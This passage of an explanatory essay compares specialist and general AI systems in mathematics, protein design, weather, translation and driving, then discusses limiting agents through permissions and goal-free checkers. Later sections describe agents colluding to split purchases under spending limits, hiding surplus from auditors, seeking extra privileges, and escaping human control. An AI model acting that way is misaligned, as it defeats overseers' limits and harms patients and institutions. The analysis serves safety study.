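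Some designers therefore divide a task into parts that their checking method can handle. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), designed for business use, breaks work into small units so that several agents can complete each one and a vote can compare their answers. It contrasts this with fixed plans in which an early failure spreads to every step that depends on it. Forecasting next week's antibiotic use would be a suitable unit, but deciding what a factory closure means for the hospital would not, because good answers could differ in many ways.

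### Agent teams that write checked proofs

The largest success for divided work so far comes from mathematics. In August 2026 a team of AI agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents wrote out the argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents produced 13 million lines in 11 days.

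The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents could use the tree to see which statements still needed proofs and which others depended on them. Each statement also had a plain-language description, so agents could find and reuse existing results.

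Mathematics suits this arrangement better than almost any other work. Someone who uses a theorem needs its statement but can ignore its proof, however long, so little information has to pass between services. In a smaller project, agents on three personal subscriptions communicated only through Prove2Me and still finished a proof of Vinogradov's theorem, a result about sums of three primes, in three days. Lean also confirms each part separately, like the click of Simon's faulty safe when one dial is set correctly, so nobody has to return to a proof it has accepted. The final proof of Fermat's theorem uses 29,511 theorems, and if each had been only 99% likely to be right without such checks, the whole proof would almost certainly have been wrong.

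Lean can't check whether a statement is worth proving, however, and the agents needed broader knowledge to judge that. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked whether one another's statements were true before anyone worked on them, which caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent reviewed a lemma, or minor theorem, that another had expected to take a few days. It realised that the proof would require Ribet's level lowering, a deep theorem that the project estimated would take months. It then found a shortcut that worked for the curve in Fermat's theorem but not for the lemma as stated. An agent that knew only its own part of the subject could have spent a long time on that lemma.

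The overall plan for dividing the task came from later mathematicians' simplified version of Wiles's proof, and the opening steps followed a blueprint from a project at Imperial College London. People wrote the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities, while agents wrote the thousands of smaller statements. The agents therefore did much more of the dividing than in the Hanoi experiment, but they started with a plan that mathematicians had already worked out.

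All the workers were copies of a general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The project is therefore almost no evidence about whether specialists with narrow knowledge could have done the parts, though it is strong evidence that a huge task can be split. Such specialists could perhaps have proved many of the routine theorems. The startup Axiom Math builds a prover with a narrower task. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), it translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then develops a proof. Five leading journals have accepted articles that include its proofs, but researchers choose the problems and write the articles around the proofs.

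Programming teams follow the same pattern. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a machine. The compiler cost about $20,000 to produce, has 100,000 lines of code, and can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. The agents were general models working on a shared project, and a computer could test the result by checking whether the compiler built Linux.

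A hospital could copy the shared tree by recording which orders depend on which forecasts, and which forecasts depend on which stock counts, so that a recall notice would lead to everything it affects. That would partly solve the problem of passing facts between programs, but someone would still have to connect each new kind of event to the right place in the tree, as the agent did when it recognised Ribet's theorem behind a minor lemma. Also, no equivalent of Lean can confirm that an order for antibiotics is right on the day the hospital places it, so the pharmacist only finds out weeks later, from how much stock is left.

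## Specialist and general systems compared on real tasks

Specialist systems still lead in predicting protein shapes and forecasting the weather. In translation, general language models have overtaken specialist systems, and some self-driving car companies now add general models to software they once trained only on driving. The domains differ in how easily people can score a result, whether designers can list the relevant facts beforehand, and what the systems learn from. The comparison also depends on what "specialist" means, because many systems with a narrow task now have very broad knowledge.

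### Protein structure and design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Predicting the shape from the chain suits a specialist system because the order of the amino acids provides most of the relevant information and laboratories can measure the right answer. Every two years, research groups compare their methods in CASP, a blind contest to predict unreleased structures. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 as far more accurate than earlier systems in the 2020 contest. AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures and families of related sequences, not from biology papers.

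Later specialist systems had a wider range but stayed within chemistry. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Meta's ESMFold uses a protein language model instead of looking up related sequences for each new protein, which made it practical to predict more than 600 million structures.

General models do much worse at this when they have to reason from the sequence alone. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's best internal model averaged a TM-score of 0.38, compared with 0.93 for ESMFold2, a newer specialist. A TM-score of 1 is a perfect match, and scores above about 0.5 usually mean two structures have the same overall fold, so the general model probably got even the fold wrong for most proteins.

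Much of this gap may come from training rather than from generality. *Calpha* (2026) describes a general-purpose language model that its developers adapted to protein structures. The model scored 0.808 on a set of 334 protein chains, but the developers also used this set to compare versions, which may have inflated the score. The original ESMFold, a specialist, did better on this set and on proteins from a recent CASP contest, with no clear difference on a third set. Another specialist, SimpleFold-3B, did better on all three. A general model can apparently come fairly close to a specialist several years old, but only after training on much the same kind of data.

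A common goal in protein design is to make a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in disease. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general models could do this with reasoning and ordinary code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of binders for five human proteins, and a laboratory made and tested 322 of them. Of these, 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding, including at least one for each target. But Faisal notes that a specialist model, SolubleMPNN, chose the amino acids for each shape, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, selected which designs to make.

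凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares GPT-6.2's 10.9% success rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist system from 2023. The two teams used different sets of targets, so the comparison is rough and may favor GPT-6.2. Only 9 of GPT-6.2's 35 successes came from the three targets that were also in the RFdiffusion study. More than half came from a single target, IL-17A, which RFdiffusion's developers had not tried.

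The general models did better at other parts of the work. When GPT-6.2 only had to write a new sequence for a known structure, 85% of its designs bound one target and 62% bound another. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing a protein around a required feature, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. On PoseBusters, a test of predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and the specialist DiffDock-L scored 50%. A stronger specialist was available, as AlphaFold 3's developers had reported a score of about 75% in 2024. The test structures were public, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have memorised some of them.

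Laboratory results are better evidence than any of these computer tests. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, its account of the protein model GPT-4b micro, OpenAI described computer tests of such models as often of limited value. GPT-4b micro combines the specialist and general approaches, because OpenAI started with a small version of its general model GPT-4o and continued training it mostly on proteins. OpenAI found that performance within this one domain improved predictably with larger models and more data.

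A general model can also be useful by running specialist programs. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave two of Anthropic's general models a cloud computing account, a reading list and about 16,000 words of instructions. The models researched each target, chose where a binder should attach, installed public design programs and ranked the results, with no human input into any design decision. Of their 1,320 designs for 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, with at least one binder for 14 of the targets. For one target, 28 of the models' 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition.

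Ten specialist programs generated the shapes of those designs, and SolubleMPNN wrote most of the sequences. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) describes the achievement as coordinating these tools rather than any new grasp of protein physics, which seems right. The experiment did not test a fixed script or a human expert using the same tools with the same budget, so we don't know how much Claude added to the hit rate. Claude clearly saved labour, because such campaigns normally need a specialist to spend days choosing settings and managing software.

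Each campaign on 14 targets had a computing budget of $50,000, or about $3,600 per target, and a campaign on a single target had $10,000. Horsman estimates that the laboratory tests cost at least another $100,000. When tests cost this much, a more accurate specialist model can pay for itself by reducing failed designs, and a general model can save money by reducing expert hours, so laboratories will probably want both.

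### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasts are even easier to score, because instruments record the actual weather a few days later. The relevant facts also fit into a long but fixed list. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Remi Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system that covers the Earth with about a million points. For each point, it takes in 227 numbers, such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights, at each of two moments six hours apart. It predicts the same numbers for six hours later, then uses that prediction as input for the next one. Forty of these steps produce a ten-day forecast.

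The weather model GraphCast learned from 39 years of records and has about 37 million weights, far fewer than even a small language model. It beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips. A ten-day forecast takes less than a minute on one chip, whereas the conventional method, which solves equations for the movement of air and heat, needs a supercomputer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces that conventional forecast, began running its own learned model alongside it in February 2025. The centre reported that the learned model used about a thousand times less energy per forecast.

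AI weather models have trouble with weather unlike anything in their training data. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). When they removed the strongest storms from a model's training data, it predicted that the most violent storms would be much weaker than they were. But if the data still included strong storms from one ocean, the model could forecast strong storms in another. This failure is not an argument for a general model, because the model lacked weather data, which training on history and medicine would not have supplied.

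Conventional models forecast such cases better because their equations hold for a record heatwave as well as for an ordinary day. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) found that conventional models still forecast record heat, cold and wind more accurately than the AI models. Conventional models are also specialists, so a forecaster who distrusts the learned models in a crisis can turn to another narrow system.

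The broader systems in this field still model only the Earth. Microsoft trained its Aurora model on more than a million hours of varied atmospheric data and then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical storms. Each adaptation took a small team four to eight weeks. Sharing the first stage of training across these tasks saves money without adding knowledge of virology or persuasion.

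Using a forecast can be a much broader task than producing one. Deciding whether to evacuate a hospital before a storm depends on the patients, the roads and the nearest free beds, and GraphCast has no information about these. Weather services have long separated forecasting from such decisions because a forecast contains almost everything the hospital needs to know about the atmosphere.

### Bar-Hillel's pen and machine translation

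In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first full-time researchers in machine translation, argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, he imagined a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children to play in, and many languages have different words for the two. English readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are.

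Neither the grammar nor a dictionary contains this information. A machine would also need an encyclopedia, and Bar-Hillel thought it "utterly chimerical" to supply one, because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. People can also work out new facts whenever they need them. He recommended that machines produce rough drafts for human translators to correct.

Bar-Hillel was right that good translation sometimes requires knowledge of the world. A translator who turns "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" into French must write *il* for "it", because "it" is the trophy and the French word for trophy is masculine. If the last word is "small", "it" is the suitcase and she must write *elle*. To choose correctly, she has to work out which object is causing the problem. But Bar-Hillel was wrong that nobody could give a machine such knowledge. He assumed that people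 would have to write it down in a form the machine could use. Language models instead pick up much of it by learning to predict text.

Machines also got further without the encyclopedia than he expected. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer as a translation system. One version learned from just 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences and beat every earlier system on a standard test. Such a network can often choose the right meaning of "pen" from nearby words like "toy", even if it hasn't learned how large a toy box is, much as the networks with a bad map of Manhattan still gave good directions. This method stops working when a sentence combines familiar words in an unfamiliar way.

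General language models now translate better than systems trained only on translations. In the Conference on Machine Translation's yearly contest, human judges placed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top group for 9 of 11 language pairs in 2024. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for most pairs in 2025, and Google began using Gemini in its own translation service that December. Translations are harder to score than weather forecasts, because a sentence has many good translations and automatic scores sometimes differ from human judgments.

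The best specialist systems start as general models. In January 2026 Google released TranslateGemma, a family of translation models made by further training its general Gemma 3 models. The 12-billion-parameter version scored better than the ordinary 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so specialising more than halved the model size needed for the same quality. A hospital could run such a model on its own computers to translate discharge instructions. The model's task would be narrow, but it would still have much of Gemma 3's broad knowledge.

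The older kind of specialist system isn't always cheaper, either. In 2025 Google charged $20 to translate a million characters with its standard service, while a small general model such as GPT-4o mini could process the same text for less than a dollar. These prices may not reflect computing costs, but they explain why a customer who only needs translation might buy a system that also knows chemistry.

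### Driving

Driving is the hardest of the four to score, because serious accidents are rare. In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. If *p* is the chance of a death per mile, the fleet needs *n* miles such that

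(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05,

which gives about 275 million miles. Developers can count minor crashes much sooner. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles than human drivers would be expected to cause.

Waymo's cars use what looks like a specialist system, with cameras, radar, laser sensors and detailed maps of the cities they serve. But no one can list in advance everything that might matter on a road. A car may meet a mattress, a funeral procession or a police officer whose gestures contradict the traffic light. Nobody can collect enough examples of each, and Waymo has turned to general models for help with such cases.

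Waymo's first published attempt to build a driving system on a general model was EMMA, a research system that Jyh-Jing Hwang and colleagues described in 2024. It adapts Gemini to take camera images and produce a planned path as text. Training it on path planning, object detection and road mapping together improved its results on all three. The system could process only a few images at a time, did not use radar or laser sensors, and needed more computing than a car can easily supply in real time.

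By December 2025 Waymo had found a compromise, which it explained in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*. One part of its software combines the sensor readings and reacts quickly. Another is a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Waymo trained this model using Gemini, then adapted it with its own driving data to handle unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the road may be physically clear, but the model can signal that the car should take another route. Waymo trains large versions of its models and then distils them into smaller ones that run in the car.

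Waymo also uses general models for simulated driving practice. In February 2026 it announced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a wide range of video and generates interactive scenes. The simulator can produce camera and laser readings for events that Waymo's cars have almost never recorded, such as a tornado. It is a world model in Zhu's broad sense, but it doesn't have to run in the car. A company could use it to train a driving system that is much narrower than the simulator.

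A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 tested the other way to handle unusual events, which is to ask a person. Waymo's cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. When a large part of the city lost power, so many requests arrived at once that answers were delayed and some cars blocked the streets. The cars handled more than 7,000 dead lights without trouble, but a system that calls for help in rare cases depends on those cases not happening all at once. Hospitals have the same problem in a drug shortage, when many unusual orders reach the pharmacist in the same week.

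### Why developers choose broader systems

Developers can spread the cost of a general model over many uses. If a model costs $1 billion to train and does 10,000 different jobs, its training costs $100,000 per job. A specialist that costs $1 million to train is far cheaper in total, but its training costs ten times as much for the one job it does. Customers also pay to run the model, so a specialist that is cheaper to run may still cost less overall for a job done millions of times a day. Most jobs, such as tracking one hospital's refrigerator inventory, come up too rarely to justify training a specialist.

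Learning a job from scratch can also be slow or dangerous. Zhu notes that trial and error may be impractical in the real world, where an agent can't reset its surroundings after a mistake. A self-driving car, for example, can't learn about mattresses by crashing into them a thousand times, but it needs fewer examples if it already has general knowledge of soft and hard objects.

This is a case of transfer, in which learning one task improves performance on another. EMMA did better on its three driving tasks when it was trained on them together, and OpenAI began its protein model with knowledge from a general one. Michaud and colleagues found a stronger form of transfer in their parity experiment, where networks learned a combined skill only when they also trained on its parts. But transfer usually comes from related tasks, so it is a clearer reason to train a driving system on many kinds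 of driving than to train it on poetry.

General models are also easier to instruct. Life scientists can ask one in plain language to design a protein with a certain number of coils, then ask it to explain the result. For this reason, *AMix-2* (2026) combines protein sequences and ordinary text in one model instead of using separate models for separate tasks. OpenAI's research model for the life sciences also has general abilities. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* calls it purpose-built, but an update, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, explains that it combines the coding and tool use of GPT-5.5, a general model, with greater strength in medicinal chemistry and genomics. It is therefore not limited to knowledge of chemistry. OpenAI made it available worldwide in September 2026, though only to organisations that it approves.

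Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives a different reason to expect tools to become more powerful. It responds to proposals like Karnofsky's, in which the system only advises and a person acts. Branwen's economic argument is that an agent will beat a tool wherever waiting for a person slows the tool down. For example, a stock-trading program that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't.

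He also argues that agents are better even at thinking. To answer a hard question well, a system has to choose which data to collect, which calculations to try and when to stop. These choices are actions too, and a system can learn to make them by the same methods used to teach a robot to walk. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, decides which lines of play to examine before it recommends a move. A system that can't make such choices must give every possibility the same attention or follow rules written in advance. So users who ask only for better answers will push developers towards agents.

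Claude's protein campaigns fit this argument well. Claude ran thousands of calculations, checked whether its scoring method recognised known binders, and devoted more computing time to promising candidates. A tool could have recommended a design program and waited for a scientist to run it. During a campaign, people messaged Claude only to tell it to resume after a technical failure.

Gwern's argument concerns actions, not breadth of knowledge. AlphaGo, for example, is an agent that knows only one game. Many of the actions he describes happen inside a computer, so a developer could let a system choose its own calculations without giving it a bank account or an email address. The argument has little force in weather forecasting, where a fixed calculation takes a minute and gives an excellent answer. It is strongest in research and business, where the best next step depends on the result of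 the last one.

### The case for specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should stop treating generality as the goal. One of their reasons is the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so none is best on every problem. They add that a system with limited energy will do better by spending it on a few tasks than by spreading it over an infinite number.

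The theorem proves less than this suggests. Its average includes problems with no pattern, such as predicting one random number from another. Translation, medicine and driving all involve people, objects and language, so what a system learns in one can help in the others. No developer is trying to build a system for an infinite number of tasks. The theorem also can't be used to predict whether a broad model will do worse than a narrow one at translation.

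A better argument is negative transfer, in which tasks compete for space in a network and make each other worse. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, but they doubt that a system trained to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. AlphaFold is their main evidence, and OpenAI's score of 0.38 on structure prediction supports their view. They also cite networks that send each input to a few of many internal "experts", which they see as specialisation inside a general model. But Mixtral's developers found no obvious match between the experts in their network of this kind and subjects such as biology or philosophy, so a developer could not get a safe, biology-free model by deleting one expert.

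They also argue that planning is much easier for an agent that faces only a few kinds of goals and surroundings, because it can exploit their structure. The weather forecast and the protein chain both have this advantage of a microworld.

All of these arguments are strongest when the specialist and the generalist have the same resources. The essay *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* bets that 1,000 narrow networks would outperform one general system with equal data, computing and memory. That may well be true for many sets of tasks, but buyers rarely face this choice, because companies have put far more money into general models than into specialists for most jobs. The essay also claims that a network with fixed weights can't carry out a plan with several stages because it can't tell which stages it has finished. Claude's 48-hour campaigns are a counterexample, since a model with fixed weights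 can keep track by reading its own notes.

Specialists can also be faster and cost less to run, which is a more practical advantage. GraphCast produces a forecast in under a minute with a tiny network, TranslateGemma uses fewer than half the parameters, and a car has to react in a fraction of a second with whatever computer fits inside it. For a task that is done constantly, speed and running cost can matter more than the cost of training.

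Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal does not support narrow AI as a safety measure. They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns, and they recommend the generic knowledge and world model it would need to learn quickly. Such a system might do only one job on a given day, but it could learn virology as readily as laundry, so it would be general-purpose under definitions that count adaptability.

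### Tasks that require general knowledge

A task *requires* general knowledge if a system without it keeps making certain mistakes, however much data and computing its developers devote to the task. General knowledge is merely *convenient* if a specialist could do the job as well, but nobody has paid to build one or the general model is easier to use. Market success isn't evidence for one over the other, since customers will buy the general model in either case.

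| | Can people score the results? | Can designers list the relevant facts? | What do the leading systems learn from? | Does a specialist lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Yes, in a laboratory | Nearly | Protein structures and sequences | Yes |
| Binder design | Yes, but tests are expensive | Only in part | Proteins, with general models to run the tools | Yes, for making the designs |
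| Weather | Yes, within days | Nearly | Decades of weather records | Yes |
| Translation | Only roughly | No | Text on almost everything | Only if it starts as a general model |
| Driving | Yes, but serious crashes are rare | No | Driving data, now with general models | Yes, with general models inside it |

Specialist systems with narrow knowledge lead on tasks where designers can list nearly all the relevant facts. Good scoring helps but isn't enough. People can score driving by counting crashes, for example, but they can't list everything that might appear on a road. The table's five rows are too few to prove a rule, and a rich supply of suitable data may explain the specialists' lead equally well. Protein researchers had decades of public structures, and weather services had decades of atmospheric measurements taken several times a day.

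Translation can require general knowledge for a novel but not for a weather bulletin. It is the task that most plausibly requires such knowledge, because examples like the trophy and the suitcase depend on facts that aren't about language. But most sentences in a parts catalogue or a weather bulletin don't depend on such facts. In 1977, a Canadian system called METEO began translating weather bulletins from English to French, and it did so successfully for decades with a small vocabulary and hand-written rules.

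Driving is harder to classify. Waymo's older software drove millions of miles safely without a language model, which suggests that ordinary driving doesn't require one, although the burning vehicle example suggests that a small share of situations might. A clean test would compare two driving systems with the same driving data and computing power, one built from a general model and one not, and count their mistakes in rare scenes. Waymo has not published such a test for its cars on public roads, so it is unclear whether the general model is necessary or just the quickest way to cover cases for which the company lacks data.

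A system can also need general knowledge during training but not afterwards. Waymo uses large models to train small ones, and a simulator that can generate tornadoes stays in the data centre. If the small model keeps only the knowledge that driving requires, Waymo gets a fairly narrow driver from a very broad model. Distilling for accuracy may not produce this narrowing by itself, because it doesn't penalise knowledge that does no harm to the model's driving.

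The hospital's routine drug orders resemble weather forecasting, and a small program could handle them cheaply. The hospital may still buy a general model for convenience, because staff can tell it about a new rule in one sentence instead of commissioning a software change. A hospital that preferred a narrow system could use one if it accepted the extra work. Orders during a shortage are more like driving past a burning vehicle, because nobody can list every possible cause beforehand.

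## Limiting what AI systems can do, by access and by law

A hospital that buys a general model to order its drugs can still limit the model to a narrow role by controlling what it can access, how much it can spend and who acts on its answers. Karnofsky proposed an extreme version of this, a tool that could only display its conclusions. Most jobs require more access than that. Governments can also set limits, but they first have to decide which systems count as general, and current definitions classify some well-known systems differently.

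### Restricting tools, permissions, memory, planning and outputs

If the ordering agent only has tools for reading stock counts and submitting orders, it can't email a supplier or move money, even if it knows how. But some tools are so general that granting one amounts to granting hundreds. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and colleagues, warns that limiting an AI to the internet is less restrictive than it may sound, because the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. Even a system with no tools can affect the world through the people who read its answers.

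Permissions limit how an agent uses a tool. The hospital might let the agent order from three suppliers and spend up to $5,000 per order, and require a pharmacist to approve anything larger. That caps the damage from any single order, but the agent can still place many bad small orders or split a large order into ten smaller ones. A limit programmed into the purchasing software is harder to get past than one written in the agent's instructions, which the agent can ignore. The software has to be secure, because agents that got stuck in the OSWorld 2.0 tests tried to gain extra privileges.

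Tight permissions can also keep an agent from seeing its own mistakes, as happened in Gupta and colleagues' tests. A hospital can avoid some of this by letting the agent read much more than it can change.

An agent with no memory between requests has trouble pursuing a plan from one week to the next. For their own system, Bengio and colleagues want every question to go to a "fresh instance", so that two identical questions always get the same answer. Using fresh instances works less well for an agent in a hospital, because stock records and old emails also carry information from day to day. If the agent can write to any of them, it can leave itself notes, which is how Claude kept track of its protein campaigns. People can also restore the memory by adding old answers to each new question.

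Developers can limit how far ahead an agent plans. Bengio and colleagues expect that any plan to take control from people would be long and complex, so an agent that plans only a few steps ahead should be unable to form one. In early 2025 they wrote that leading models planned well only over fairly few steps. Claude's 48-hour campaigns suggest that this natural limit is disappearing, so developers would now have to impose one. Such a limit would make agents much less useful for some jobs. An agent that plans one day ahead won't build up a reserve for a three-week truck drivers' strike. It could also still do harm within that day, for example by canceling tomorrow's insulin.

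The hospital can also restrict the form of the agent's outputs. A table of drugs and quantities leaves almost no room for a persuasive argument or a harmful computer program. The numbers can still be wrong, and they can change events. If every hospital in a region sees a forecast that an antibiotic will run out, they will all stock up and cause the shortage. Bengio and colleagues would avoid such self-fulfilling predictions by asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. That stops the system from steering events through its choice of forecast, but the hospital still has to guess how other hospitals will react.

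Many organisations rely on a person to approve an AI system's outputs before anyone acts on them. Relins and Birks think this works for a tool that returns a score, because the reviewer adds information that the tool lacks. When a general model writes a whole analysis, they think the reviewer can find its mistakes only by knowing or working out the right analysis, so the model saves little time. That seems right for a ten-page briefing on a drug shortage, but it is too pessimistic about work that is easier to check than to do, such as a proof in Lean.

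### Checking an agent's actions with a system that has no goals

Bengio and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence includes knowledge and the ability to reason with it. A system is goal-directed if it prefers some outcomes to others and acts accordingly, as a chess program prefers winning. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most disasters caused by such an escape.

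They would restrict both the intelligence and the affordances of a narrow agent. A developer could train the agent on a limited set of data, or distil it from a general model, and then let it act only within its own domain, such as driving a car or running the robots in a drug laboratory. They say that people might operate such an agent safely if its abilities were limited enough, but they don't say how anyone would know how limited is enough.

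Their main proposal, called Scientist AI, would have broad knowledge but no goals. One part generates theories that could explain the available data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. The other part answers questions with probabilities averaged over those theories. Because each question has one correct probability, the system should be unable to choose an answer based on the effects it would have.

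A Scientist AI could check another system's actions before they take effect. Suppose the ordering agent proposes to buy every vial of an antibiotic in the region, and the hospital has a rule against depriving patients of treatment. "Patients" might mean this hospital's patients or everyone's. The Scientist AI might give the first reading a weight of 80% and the second 20%, and estimate that the order has a 1% chance of breaking the rule on the first reading and a 60% chance on the second. The overall chance is

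0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.128.

If the hospital blocks anything above 20%, this order passes. Bengio and colleagues also describe a stricter test, which blocks an action if it is too risky under any plausible reading, and the order fails it. The stricter test protects against loopholes in the wording of a rule, but it will also block some good orders, probably in unusual weeks, and send them to an already busy pharmacist.

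They would also have the system reject questions whose premise is nearly impossible. The probability of an answer *Y*, given a premise *X*, is

*P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*X* and *Y*) / *P*(*X*),

which has no definite value when *P*(*X*) is zero, so the system could return any number without being wrong. A hospital would have to set the cut-off carefully, since two factories closing in the same week may also look nearly impossible until it happens.

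This plan moves the need for broad knowledge from the agent to the checker. Bengio and colleagues require the checker to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and they expect to build the first versions by further training existing language models. Those models learned from human writing and from rewards, which the researchers identify as sources of unwanted goals, so the early checkers would lack the main safety property of the full design. The researchers also call for more research on whether even the full design could guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals.

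Several restricted agents may also get around their limits together. Bengio and colleagues explain that collusion needs no special programming, because two agents will cooperate at people's expense if that makes it easier for both to reach their goals. Suppose a hospital rewards its ordering agent for avoiding shortages and its payments agent for clearing invoices quickly. The ordering agent could split a large purchase into pieces below the $5,000 limit, and the payments agent could approve them all without questioning the number. Both would score well, and neither would exceed its permissions. The risk is greatest among copies of one model, which are likely to share the same goals. A good reason to want a checker with no goals is that it would gain nothing from colluding, whereas a checker adapted from the same model as the agents might gain something.

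### Harmless jobs and dangerous abilities

Limits on actions are less reassuring if ordinary jobs require dangerous abilities. During a shortage, a hospital wants its agent to write an email that persuades a supplier to serve it first, but persuasion is one of the abilities that Bengio and colleagues would leave out of a narrow system. An agent that protects the ordering software needs knowledge of how intruders get in. A checker that screens orders for laboratory supplies needs enough knowledge of virology to recognise a dangerous combination. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could misuse a Scientist AI to design biological weapons, and would have a second copy of it screen its answers.

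Even a harmless-sounding goal can also cause trouble. An agent told only to prevent shortages might hoard drugs that other hospitals need, or hide its surplus from an auditor who would redistribute it. In an extreme example from Bengio and colleagues, a system told to reduce deadly diseases could succeed by eliminating all life. The hospital could add rules against such tricks, but it would have to anticipate every one.

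Some of these jobs can be redesigned to leave the agent little scope for persuasion. For example, the supplier could accept only a form with a quantity, a date and a medical reason from a fixed list. The hospital might then get its antibiotic later than a rival with a more persuasive agent. Where such a redesign is impossible, the restriction makes a dangerous ability harder to use but leaves it in the model.

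Narrow systems can also be dangerous. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs only a model that is very good at biology, and that large cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. The article accepts that loss of control does depend on general intelligence, so it is compatible with Bengio and colleagues' view that a protein predictor is unlikely to escape. But someone with a laboratory could still use the predictor's output to cause harm.

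For such a system, limits on tools and memory do not address the danger, and the operator has to restrict who can use it, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind. General models raise the same concern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. If anyone can download a model, its operator cannot restrict who uses it.

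A defender of limits can reply that they don't have to work every time. Suppose the ordering agent proposes a seriously harmful order once in 1,000 orders, the checker misses 10% of these, and the spending limit fails to stop 20% of the ones it misses. If the failures are independent, a harmful order gets through with probability

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002,

or once in 50,000 orders. If the checker is a copy of the agent and misses everything the agent gets wrong, the rate rises to once in 5,000. That is still five times better than no limits at all.

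This is a good reply for drug orders, where most mistakes are limited and people can correct them. It is weaker for biological weapons, because many people can try and one success may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Aviation regulators keep the chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can yet measure the risks of AI nearly that precisely. An operator can therefore know that a limit reduces the risk without knowing whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

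### How European law identifies a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes special duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Officials can't test a model on every possible task, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) offers a simpler way to identify general-purpose models, based on how much computing went into a model and what it produces.

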